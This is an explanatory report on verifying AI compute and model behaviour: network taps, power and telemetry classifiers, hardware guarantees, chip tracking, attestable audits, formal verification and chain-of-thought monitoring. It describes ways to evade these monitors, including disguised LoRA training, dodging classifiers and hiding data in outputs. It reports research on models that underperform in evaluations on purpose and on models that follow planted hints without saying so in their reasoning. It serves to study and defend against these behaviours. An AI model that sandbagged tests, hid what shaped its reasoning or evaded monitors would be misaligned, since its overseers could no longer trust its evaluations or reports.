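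A host can also stop the logging. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* points out that an infrastructure operator can shut down a protected workload even though it cannot read the data inside. If the logger normally sends an outsider a new hash every minute, the outsider will notice when the hashes stop, but will not learn what happened while they were missing.

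To test whether entries are true, the hospital needs a record from a different source, such as the pharmacy's own list of orders. If the pharmacy received 41 orders from the agent in a day and the agent's log contains 40, either an order bypassed the gateway or an entry is missing. Comparing the drug and dose in each order would also expose a false entry that left the total unchanged. The two lists can still share a mistake that began earlier. If a nurse forgot to record a patient's allergy, the agent's log will contain an accurate entry showing that the agent checked for allergies and found none.

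## Checks between parties that do not trust each other

Attestation, replay and cryptographic proofs cover only the work that the cloud company declares, so none of them would reveal that it had trained a new model on the hospital's patient records. A regulator who wants to rule this out needs evidence about everything the company's chips did. States that agreed to limit AI training would have the same problem checking one another's compliance, and they would have more to gain from cheating.

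*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared work into accounting for all the computing in known data centres and confirming that nobody has a hidden one. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Some of the evidence would come from whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies, and the rest from equipment in or around the chips.

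### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. Stock exchanges already use taps. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* gives the example of Deutsche Börse, which installed 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its network traffic.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier, which might be a regulator or a rival state, would never see the traffic itself:

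1. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The data centre's operator stores the traffic.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers.
4. Those computers rerun the declared work and check that it accounts for the traffic.

The operator could still train a model in secret, but would have to send it out through a tapped cable. If the operator disguised the model as ordinary answers, a random check might select that traffic, and rerunning the approved model would not reproduce it.

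The operator may suspect that the tap sends out more than hashes, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives. The verifier worries that the operator will hide messages in parts of a packet that normally contain arbitrary numbers. The device overwrites those parts with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate them, each side commits to a number, then both reveal them, and the device compares the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

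#### What can still get out

The model's answers are the largest remaining leak. Replay that tolerates rounding leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the leak could reach

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, an operator could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Bit-exact replay would remove most of the room for hidden data. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring that room directly by testing how well a permitted computation predicts each output token, since better predictions leave less room.

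An operator could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would leak about 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to steal a model but enough to report a yes-or-no result from a secret calculation.

The verifier could fill a machine's spare memory with random data and demand pieces of it at unpredictable moments, leaving less memory for secret calculations. A machine that had overwritten the data would have to fetch it from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds and fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the delay might expose the cheating. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell two servers apart this way.

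The taps also work only if data has no other way out. A radio transmitter, a signal in the power line or even a pattern of heat could bypass them, so the building needs guards and inspections. Nobody has built the complete device. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built traffic-cleaning devices that work at that higher speed.

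#### Who checks the samples

The isolated computers have to handle the operator's secrets and give the verifier an accurate result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a data centre both sides trust might take years of collaboration, because any company in the chip supply chain could have added a backdoor. Cankaya would instead use at least three small clusters from different suppliers, including one that each side trusts and one that a third party trusts. All the clusters would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if their results matched.

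A mismatch might mean cheating, but it might also come from a flipped bit or a software bug. This matters because the scheme relies on deterrence. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > G

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain. An operator who can plausibly blame a malfunction faces a smaller L. A verifier who treats every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, so the two sides need to settle in advance how they will investigate a mismatch.

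### Power use

Training and inference (running a finished model) use power differently. Inference uses only forward passes, which compute an output from an input. A training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The chip then updates the weights. Memory speed probably limits this update, so the chip's power use briefly drops.

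In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and copying data. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time.

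They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The most effective disguise hid brief LoRA updates in a long stream of ordinary inference. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The table gives the share of disguised runs that the classifier detected, as 95% intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on undisguised runs only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
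|---|---|---|
| Splitting each weight update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra rule looks for the drop in power during a weight update:

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average) / (median level)

If the median level is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which is typical of the LoRA disguise. The rule flags a recording if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 to 0.47, depending on the version of the classifier) and the signal during the drop is mostly low-frequency. But Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule specifically to catch diluted LoRA, so the 98–100% result does not show how it would perform against a new trick. The rule also caused some false alarms on recordings they had not used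 to set the threshold.

Disguise slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models with published figures, compared with ordinary training of all the weights. The operator can't edit readings from a probe the regulator owns, though someone has to install and guard the probe.

The study's main weakness is its narrow range of conditions. It used one GPU, and its inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts. They did not include the token-by-token generation of answers, which a monitor in a commercial data centre would probably see most often.

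Power meters could also help a regulator account for a data centre's total work. Suppose the meters show that 1,000 GPUs were busy for a full day, or 24,000 GPU-hours. If the declared work should have taken 18,000 GPU-hours, the other 6,000 need an explanation. The operator might say that its software is inefficient. To test that claim, the regulator has to estimate how fast the work could have run, and Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate among the unsolved research problems.

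### Usage telemetry

GPUs already have counters that record their activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second, including those for power, temperature, memory use and data transfer. Reading them does not measurably slow the GPU or reveal any prompts or weights.

They recorded 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a GPU was training, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of the readings from other work. In a data centre with 10,000 busy GPUs and no training, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms at any moment. A regulator would have to look for alarms that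 persist, or set a stricter threshold and miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari developed their disguises over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each round. The first classifier, trained only on undisguised work, detected as little as 6% of the training under some first-round disguises. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on.

A real cheater would try a new disguise, so they also tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it on the others. It detected an average of 95.2% of disguised training runs, or 92.2% when they included attackers who knew how the classifier worked. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, which is the accuracy over all runs.) Disguised training on several GPUs was the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more.

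The attackers with inside knowledge did much better. One of them ran a copy of the classifier and switched to other work whenever the copy's estimated probability of training reached 30%. Such methods evaded the existing classifier up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other attacks of this kind, the classifier caught 43–87% of the attacks it had not seen. Detection was lowest for LoRA, as in the power study.

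So these monitors are better suited to finding a huge secret training run than to protecting the hospital. A cloud company that secretly fine-tuned a model on one hospital's records would probably use LoRA on a few GPUs, which is close to the hardest case in both studies.

Telemetry works best when a cloud company monitors its own customers, who do not control the software that reads the counters. If a regulator monitors the cloud company, the company could replay readings from a day when it followed the rules. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that hardware protects the counters, signs the readings and attests the classifier.

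### A secure processor beside the accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are one proposed way to provide that protection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that puts a separate "guarantee processor" and the AI accelerator side by side in a protective enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this processor, so it can count calculations and could refuse work that breaks a rule. Because the rules would be software, the parties could change them without replacing the chips.

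The processor would install a new rule only if the agreed parties had signed it. If two states each held a key, the processor would reject a rule signed by only one of them. Either state could therefore delay an urgent security fix by withholding its signature.

The enclosure should at least show when someone has opened it. Ansari considers tamper evidence a more realistic standard than a box that nobody can open, and compares it with international nuclear inspections. A cheater who got past the seal would still have to avoid detection at the next inspection.

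All of this is still a proposal. Ansari cites one review that found no working prototype of on-chip metering, and another that estimated leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the accelerator. The H100 already counts its calculations, but firmware can access the counters, and their designers intended them for debugging, not for resisting a dishonest owner.

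Building security into the accelerator itself would also make mistakes expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that if a hardware flaw could not be fixed in software, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Where the chips are

A guarantee processor or a tap reveals nothing about chips in a data centre unknown to the inspector. Governments could use satellites and informants to look for hidden sites, or they could track chips from the factory onwards.

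One way to track a chip is to send it a random number, which it signs and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access might extract the chip's key. Another device in an approved place could then answer for a smuggled chip. They propose identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead, and report up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests.

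The proposed US Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and report suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A House committee's version from March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. That mechanism could be periodic inspections instead of location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress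 moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress still has to pass. The same week, NVIDIA said it would require certain cloud providers outside the US to use its own tracking technology.

### What is ready

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
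| Network taps | Commercial taps, and a software simulation of the two-sided design | A working device, tested by attackers |
| Power sensors | Tests on one H200 | Tests on other chips, on clusters and on token-by-token generation |
| Telemetry | A classifier tested on nine GPU models | Counters that the operator cannot falsify |
| Guarantee processor | Open designs for small secure processors | A prototype attached to an AI accelerator |
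| Location checks | Tracking technology from NVIDIA, and small tests of GPU fingerprints | A large-scale test against someone who has extracted a key |

Ansari published two broader surveys in 2026, each rating 20 mechanisms. In the April survey, which covers hardware, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as on-chip metering and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature. Ansari also notes that nobody had systematically tested workload classifiers against deliberately disguised workloads. The telemetry and power studies have since begun this testing.

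The September survey, *Beyond Training*, covers 20 mechanisms that apply when a model is in use. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The readiness rating measures only whether the underlying technology is available, not whether it would withstand an attack.

These ratings are largely one person's judgement. For the September survey, a second rater assessed the readiness of seven of the 20 mechanisms and matched the original rating on five. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. This sample is too small to show much about the other 13 mechanisms, and the second rater did not rate any mechanisms against different adversaries.

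### Objections to monitoring

A system that watches everything a data centre does could expose trade secrets and private data. Narrow signals reduce the risk, since temperature readings contain no patients' names and the taps send out only hashes. But power readings are more revealing than they seem. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a neural network's structure and weights. Their own classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6% when it used about 38,000 readings a second instead of ten million, so a regulator could use a much slower sensor as a precaution. They did not test how much secret information such a sensor would still pick up.

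A government that can block another country's chips might use that power in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would make this harder. Baker and colleagues also describe a system in which chips need regular licences to keep running. The operator's own licensing chips would issue these licences, and the verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one.

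The monitoring equipment could itself contain a hidden transmitter or a way to sabotage the data centre. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs that both sides examine, scanning the finished devices, and taking apart a random sample. Cankaya doubts that inspection can rule out tampering in a complex chip, because researchers have created malicious circuits by changing only the impurities in the silicon. These circuits are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own processors, and both need to inspect only simple parts such as the glass splitters.

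Open designs also help cheats, who can practise on a copy until they find a method that works. Rahman and Tajdari published their classifier anyway and invited others to defeat it, because retraining had enabled it to detect every disguise they had already seen. A regulator could publish the hardware design and keep its latest classifier secret, but an operator accused of secret training would then have no way to check the accusation.

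## From correct execution to evidence about behaviour

The approved model can give dangerous advice about warfarin even when every check described so far passes. Machines can still supply some evidence about the advice. Hardware can certify that a particular model got a certain score on a given test, and a program can sometimes prove that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given range.

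### Signed test results

A developer who reports a score of 95% on a drug-safety test might have tested a different model, dropped the hard questions or marked the answers generously. The regulator could rerun the test, but the developer may not want to hand over the weights. The regulator may not want to hand over the questions either, in case the developer trains the model on them. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose bringing the two together inside a TEE:

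1. The TEE starts from a public software image and issues an attestation report containing a new encryption key.
2. The developer checks the report and sends the encrypted model. The auditor does the same with the questions and the scoring code.
3. The TEE hashes everything it received, runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes to the overall score. The statement goes into a public log.
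4. When the model enters service, a TEE loads it only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer then comes with a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the test score.

The hospital can therefore trace an answer about warfarin to a model with a known score, without seeing the weights or the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves, so it had to run on an ordinary processor with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits. It answered 500 prompts from each of three tests at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The team expected that a GPU with a confidential mode could reduce the cost to about five times that of the ordinary GPU.

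The protocol lets a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with a signed record of the conversion between them. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full 16-bit version on the GPU scored 58.9%, so a regulator should be wary of treating the two scores as interchangeable. The scoring code matters nearly as much. Excluding answers that the code could not read raised the compressed model's score from 51.4% to 57.4%, and the TEE would have signed either result.

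#### Property attestation

A signed score is one example of property attestation, in which hardware signs evidence that a model or dataset has a stated property. *Laminator* (2024) used Intel's SGX, an older kind of TEE, to support the "cards" that developers publish to describe their models and data. It ran the whole computation inside one protected area of the processor, which suits small classifiers but not language models.

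Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extend the idea to language models on an H100 with Intel TDX. One difficulty is that large datasets stay on a disk that the host controls, so the host could swap a record after the TEE had hashed the file. PAL\*M instead hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs read records in random order, which would change the result of an ordinary hash chain, so PAL\*M multiplies the hashes together in a finite field:

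total = h(record₁, 1) × h(record₂, 2) × … × h(recordₙ, n)

Multiplying the hashes in any order gives the same product. Each hash also covers its record's position in the dataset, so the product changes if the host swaps two records.

The team tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. The table gives the extra time as a share of the total running time.

| Operation | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
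|---|---|---|
| Test on MMLU | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Translation test | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Chat session of 50 questions | 3.8–11.4% | Does not apply |
| Single question | 45.5–66.4% | Does not apply |

The running time for a single question to Llama rose from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds, mostly because PAL\*M hashed the model first. A service that hashes the model once and then answers many questions avoids most of this delay. Testing a model in a TEE with a GPU therefore adds little enough delay that a regulator could require it.

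The evidence depends on the TEE's security, because a host that can forge attestation reports could also forge a test result. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model. Schnabl and colleagues, writing before TEE.fail, relied on memory encryption to stop them.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could prove that a model with secret weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public inputs. Schnabl and colleagues considered this method orders of magnitude slower than their own. Proving has since become much faster, but the developer can still train the model on the test inputs if they are public.

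### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the model answers 3,000 questions about drug interactions and makes no dangerous mistakes. As with spot checks, a failure rate of p gives n clean answers in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system gives 3,000 test answers and none is dangerous, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of dangerous answers is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The test therefore cannot rule out a rate of one dangerous answer in a thousand. At that rate, a hospital that asks 50,000 questions a year would get 50 dangerous answers.

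To lower the bound to one in a million, the regulator would need three million clean answers. At two minutes each, a doctor would need 100,000 hours to mark them. A program would have to do most of the marking, and the regulator would have to raise the bound to allow for dangerous answers the program missed.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the questions the hospital will ask. Three thousand rewordings of 30 questions are closer to 30 independent trials than to 3,000. Questions written by pharmacists may not resemble a nurse's shorthand, and they almost certainly won't contain the trigger for a backdoor. Schnabl and colleagues also cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. A model that could recognise a test might also behave better than usual during it, and the TEE would then sign a correctly computed but misleading score.

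Changing the settings can invalidate the bound too. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave one model the same prompt. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

They also developed a way to calculate a minimum failure rate. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A search program can look for harmful answers and add up their probabilities. If it finds two, with probabilities of 0.02% and 0.01%, the model's failure rate on that prompt is at least 0.03%, with no sampling error. This could justify rejecting a model but not approving one, because the search may have missed other harmful answers.

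A developer could also repeat the test until the model passed every question. A model that fails on 0.1% of questions has about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 questions in a test. Over 20 attempts, with new questions each time, the chance of at least one such pass is about 64%. The regulator should therefore insist that the public log list every attempt.

### Proving a property for every input

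Formal verification of a neural network covers a whole set of inputs at once. The aim is to prove a statement of the form

for every x in X, f(x) is in S

where X is the set of inputs, f is the network and S is the set of safe outputs. The verifier, here a program, tries to prove the statement or find an input that breaks it.

Many networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Suppose a tiny network takes the difference d between a patient's blood reading and the target, and computes

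y = ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d)

The hospital wants proof that y never exceeds 0.3 when d is between −0.2 and 0.2. At least one of the two terms is always 0, so the true maximum is 0.2.

The simplest verifiers calculate a range for each part separately. ReLU(d) is between 0 and 0.2, and so is ReLU(−d), so their sum is between 0 and 0.4. That calculation is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 0.3, because it allows both terms to be 0.2 at once. Splitting the problem on the sign of d closes the gap:

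| Case | ReLU(d) | ReLU(−d) | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| d from 0 to 0.2 | At most 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| d from −0.2 to 0 | 0 | At most 0.2 | 0.2 |

A verifier can also keep d in the calculation. Over this range, the graph of ReLU lies on or below a straight line, which gives

ReLU(d) ≤ 0.5 × (d + 0.2)

ReLU(−d) ≤ 0.5 × (−d + 0.2)

When the verifier adds the two lines, d cancels and leaves exactly 0.2, without any splitting. In larger networks, the bounds from such lines are usually not exact. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the leading program uses linear bounds first and splits the problem when they are too loose. Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 undecided ReLUs could in principle need 2^300 cases. The general problem is NP-complete, which means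 nobody knows a method that is fast on every network.

#### What current verifiers can handle

Verification programs compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 statements and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Participants vote on which problems to include in this track, so its 94% success rate is probably higher than it would be on problems a hospital would bring.

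| Network in the competition | Number of weights | Typical statement to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | The class stays the same for a range of encoded sentences |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set rules for ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The class stays the same when every pixel changes slightly |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The class stays the same when one or more pixels change |

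One of the sentence classifiers addresses a problem similar to the hospital's, because it is meant to help chatbots avoid harmful medical advice. A larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then draws a box around the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence and tries to prove that the small classifier gives the same result everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the larger model, and the box may leave out rewordings that nobody thought of.

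Verification often fails even for networks trained to be easy to verify. One image classifier in the competition gave the right answer for 83.5% of its test images, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the answer stayed right under small changes to the pixels.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The organisers eventually want every program to output a proof that a separate checker can test. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) warns that existing techniques cannot rule out faults in the software that runs the network. Its benchmark includes networks of up to 170,000 weights.

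#### The distance to language models

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes verification of transformers, the type of network behind language models, as being at "a very early stage". Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested their method on ten small models that classify text as positive or negative.

Attention is a large part of the difficulty. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that finding the worst case for a single attention head (each layer usually has several) can be NP-hard with only two tokens. Ataei also calculated bounds for every head of GPT-2 small, typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those from earlier methods. But each bound covers only one of the model's 144 heads, so it does not bound what the model writes.

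Choosing the set of inputs is another problem. Most methods allow every number that represents a word to shift slightly, but these shifts may not correspond to any real change in wording. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead builds its sets from rewordings of a sentence. On one very small model, this approach revealed a difference between two attention heads that looked identical under the usual method.

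Checking every possible text is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 inputs of ten tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that a practical verifier needs a set of inputs that can be described compactly, for example by a grammar.

For some narrow questions, the hospital could do without a verifier. If it only asked "Can a patient on warfarin take X?", with X from a list of 2,000 drugs, the regulator could run all 2,000 questions at temperature zero and have a pharmacist read the answers. If the hospital's machines reproduced the computation bit for bit, the pharmacist's review would cover every permitted question. Adding the patient's notes to the prompt would again create too many possible inputs to check.

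### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then shows that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

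Suppose an AI system proposes warfarin doses. Doctors measure the drug's effect with a number called the INR, which rises as blood clots more slowly. In an invented and much simplified world model, each milligram raises the INR by between 0.1 and 0.3. The specification is that the INR must not exceed 4. For a patient whose INR is 2.5, a dose of D milligrams is safe if

2.5 + 0.3 × D ≤ 4

so the verifier approves any dose up to 5 mg. It does not have to examine the network that proposed the dose.

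#### The world model

The world model may be wrong. If the patient has just started an antibiotic that doubles warfarin's effect, and the model leaves it out, a 5 mg dose could raise the INR to 5.5 even though the proof is valid. Nobody has a complete mathematical description of a patient, let alone of what a doctor will do after reading an answer.

The proposal's answer is that a world model need not be complete. It needs only enough detail for the specification, and it should overestimate the relevant effects where possible. In this example, a range of 0.1 to 0.6 per milligram would allow for the antibiotic. But the limit would then fall to 2.5 mg for every patient with that INR, and some of them would get too little. Overestimating also doesn't account for effects that nobody has thought of.

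#### The specification

An upper limit on INR protects patients from bleeding but not from the clots that warfarin is meant to prevent. A system could satisfy the limit by never prescribing warfarin. The rule "do not harm the patient" covers both dangers, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula.

Supporters can answer that narrow rules are still worth having, and that the proposal's definition allows several specifications at once. This is a good answer for dosing, where a lower limit on the INR would deal with the clots. It is much weaker for a system that gives open-ended advice, because the list of possible harms has no clear end.

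#### The verifier

Verifiers cannot yet prove much about large networks, but a guarantee for a language model may not require proofs about the network itself. The dosing example suggests that a small program can check each proposed action instead. The definition also allows a guarantee that only puts an upper bound on the probability of breaking the specification.

Checking actions works only if every action passes through the verifier, as with a reference monitor. The verifier also needs a world model that tracks earlier actions. Two 5 mg doses would each pass the check above if the second request still used the INR from before the first dose, but together they could raise the INR to 5.5. When the system's only action is to show text to a doctor, the verifier would need a model of how doctors respond to that text.

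So the proposal is most convincing for narrow systems in well-understood settings. The hospital could use it for an infusion pump or a dosing tool much sooner than for a general medical assistant.

### When AI writes the proofs

In 2026, AI systems proved several famous open problems in mathematics and wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer could check. A proof checker such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. The same ability should make it cheaper to verify software. Few companies could afford to have people write a proof as long as the one for AWS's isolation engine. If AI can do most of that work, a small supplier might be able to offer a verified gateway for a hospital's AI agents.

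AI can also write the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University used Anthropic's Claude Code to create Vibecheck in two months, and it came second in VNN-COMP. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong results for it in the main track.

Large networks remain hard to verify even with better proof-writing, because the number of cases can still grow exponentially. An AI also cannot prove a false statement, so if a model sometimes gives dangerous advice about warfarin, no AI can prove that it never does. More than a third of the problems that α,β-CROWN settled ended in a counterexample, meaning that the property being checked was false.

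Somebody also has to state the right property to prove. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a dosing program and prove that the dose never exceeds 10 mg. A program that always returns 0 meets this requirement, and the Lean proof checker would accept the proof. The hospital could also require the program to follow its dosing table, but if the table is for adults, Lean would accept the proof even though the program might then give a child an adult dose.

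Better specification languages would help a little. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses "properties" for what current verifiers check and reserves "specifications" for something more general. With the competition's new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, users can specify how two runs of the same network should compare. The hospital could require, for example, that if two patients differ only in their INR, the one with the higher INR never gets the higher dose. A pharmacist can see that this rule is sensible without knowing the ideal dose for either patient.

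An AI could suggest such rules as well as write the program and the proof. The pharmacist would then have to read only the rules, but read them closely, because the proof checker cannot detect a missing rule.

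## Machine checks and what people can read

A pharmacist can read a dosing rule and notice what is missing. Most of what the hospital's model does follows no written rule, so people who want to judge it have to read the developer's documentation, the reasoning trace the model writes before it answers, or descriptions of its activations. Researchers produce these descriptions with interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a network.

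### Documentation

Developers publish system cards, which are reports on how they tested a new model and what they found. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about how well people can monitor their models by reading traces. They chose five measurements from a list of 21:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw traces and the relevant details of the model's design
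- how readable the traces are
- how faithful they are
- how much harmful behaviour a monitor misses
- how much the traces help a monitor that can already see the model's actions

None of the three companies reported all five properties, although at least one company reported each. The companies define and test the same property in different ways, so a hospital could not use the figures to choose between models. Most of the figures come from the developers' private tests, which nobody can repeat without the raw traces.

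### Reasoning traces

Suppose the model advises against the antibiotic, and its trace explains that the drug slows the breakdown of warfarin. The answer may be correct, the trace may be a valid argument for it, and the trace may be faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. Any of these can be true without the others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) separates correct answers from valid traces, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a faithful trace can still be wrong. If the model relied on an outdated list of interactions, a faithful trace will contain the same mistake. If the model copied "avoid" from an old note in the patient's record and then wrote a sound argument about pharmacology, the trace is valid but unfaithful.

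*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact definition. Let P be the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt affects the answer through the trace:

P → C → A

One requirement is that

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

The left side measures how much the prompt still reveals about the answer to someone who already knows the trace. If it is close to zero, the trace contains everything in the prompt that matters to the answer. But a model could choose an answer directly from the prompt and then write a trace that implies it. Researchers also need to test whether the model used the trace, for example by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

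Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can mislead its reader. Each needs a different test:

| Problem | Test | Sign of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification | Plant a hint in the prompt | The hint changes the answer, but the trace does not mention it |
| The model needs the extra computing steps, but the words do not reflect what it computes | Delete or alter parts of the trace | The answer does not change as the words would suggest |
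| The wording contains a hidden code | Paraphrase the trace | The model does worse, although the meaning is the same |

#### Planting hints

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted hints in prompts for eleven models from six families. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. A simple hint put a wrong answer in a tag beside the question. A complex hint gave a rule that the model had to work through to reach the wrong answer. Another AI model judged whether each reasoning trace acknowledged the hint.

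The main result is the difference

Δ = (share of questions where the model followed the hint without acknowledging it) − (share where it chose the same wrong answer with no hint)

With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for two open models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without disclosing the reason about 38 more times than it would have chosen that answer anyway. With complex hints, Δ fell close to zero for most models, including GPT-5.5 at 0.05. The highest was 0.17, for a Qwen model given a different kind of complex hint.

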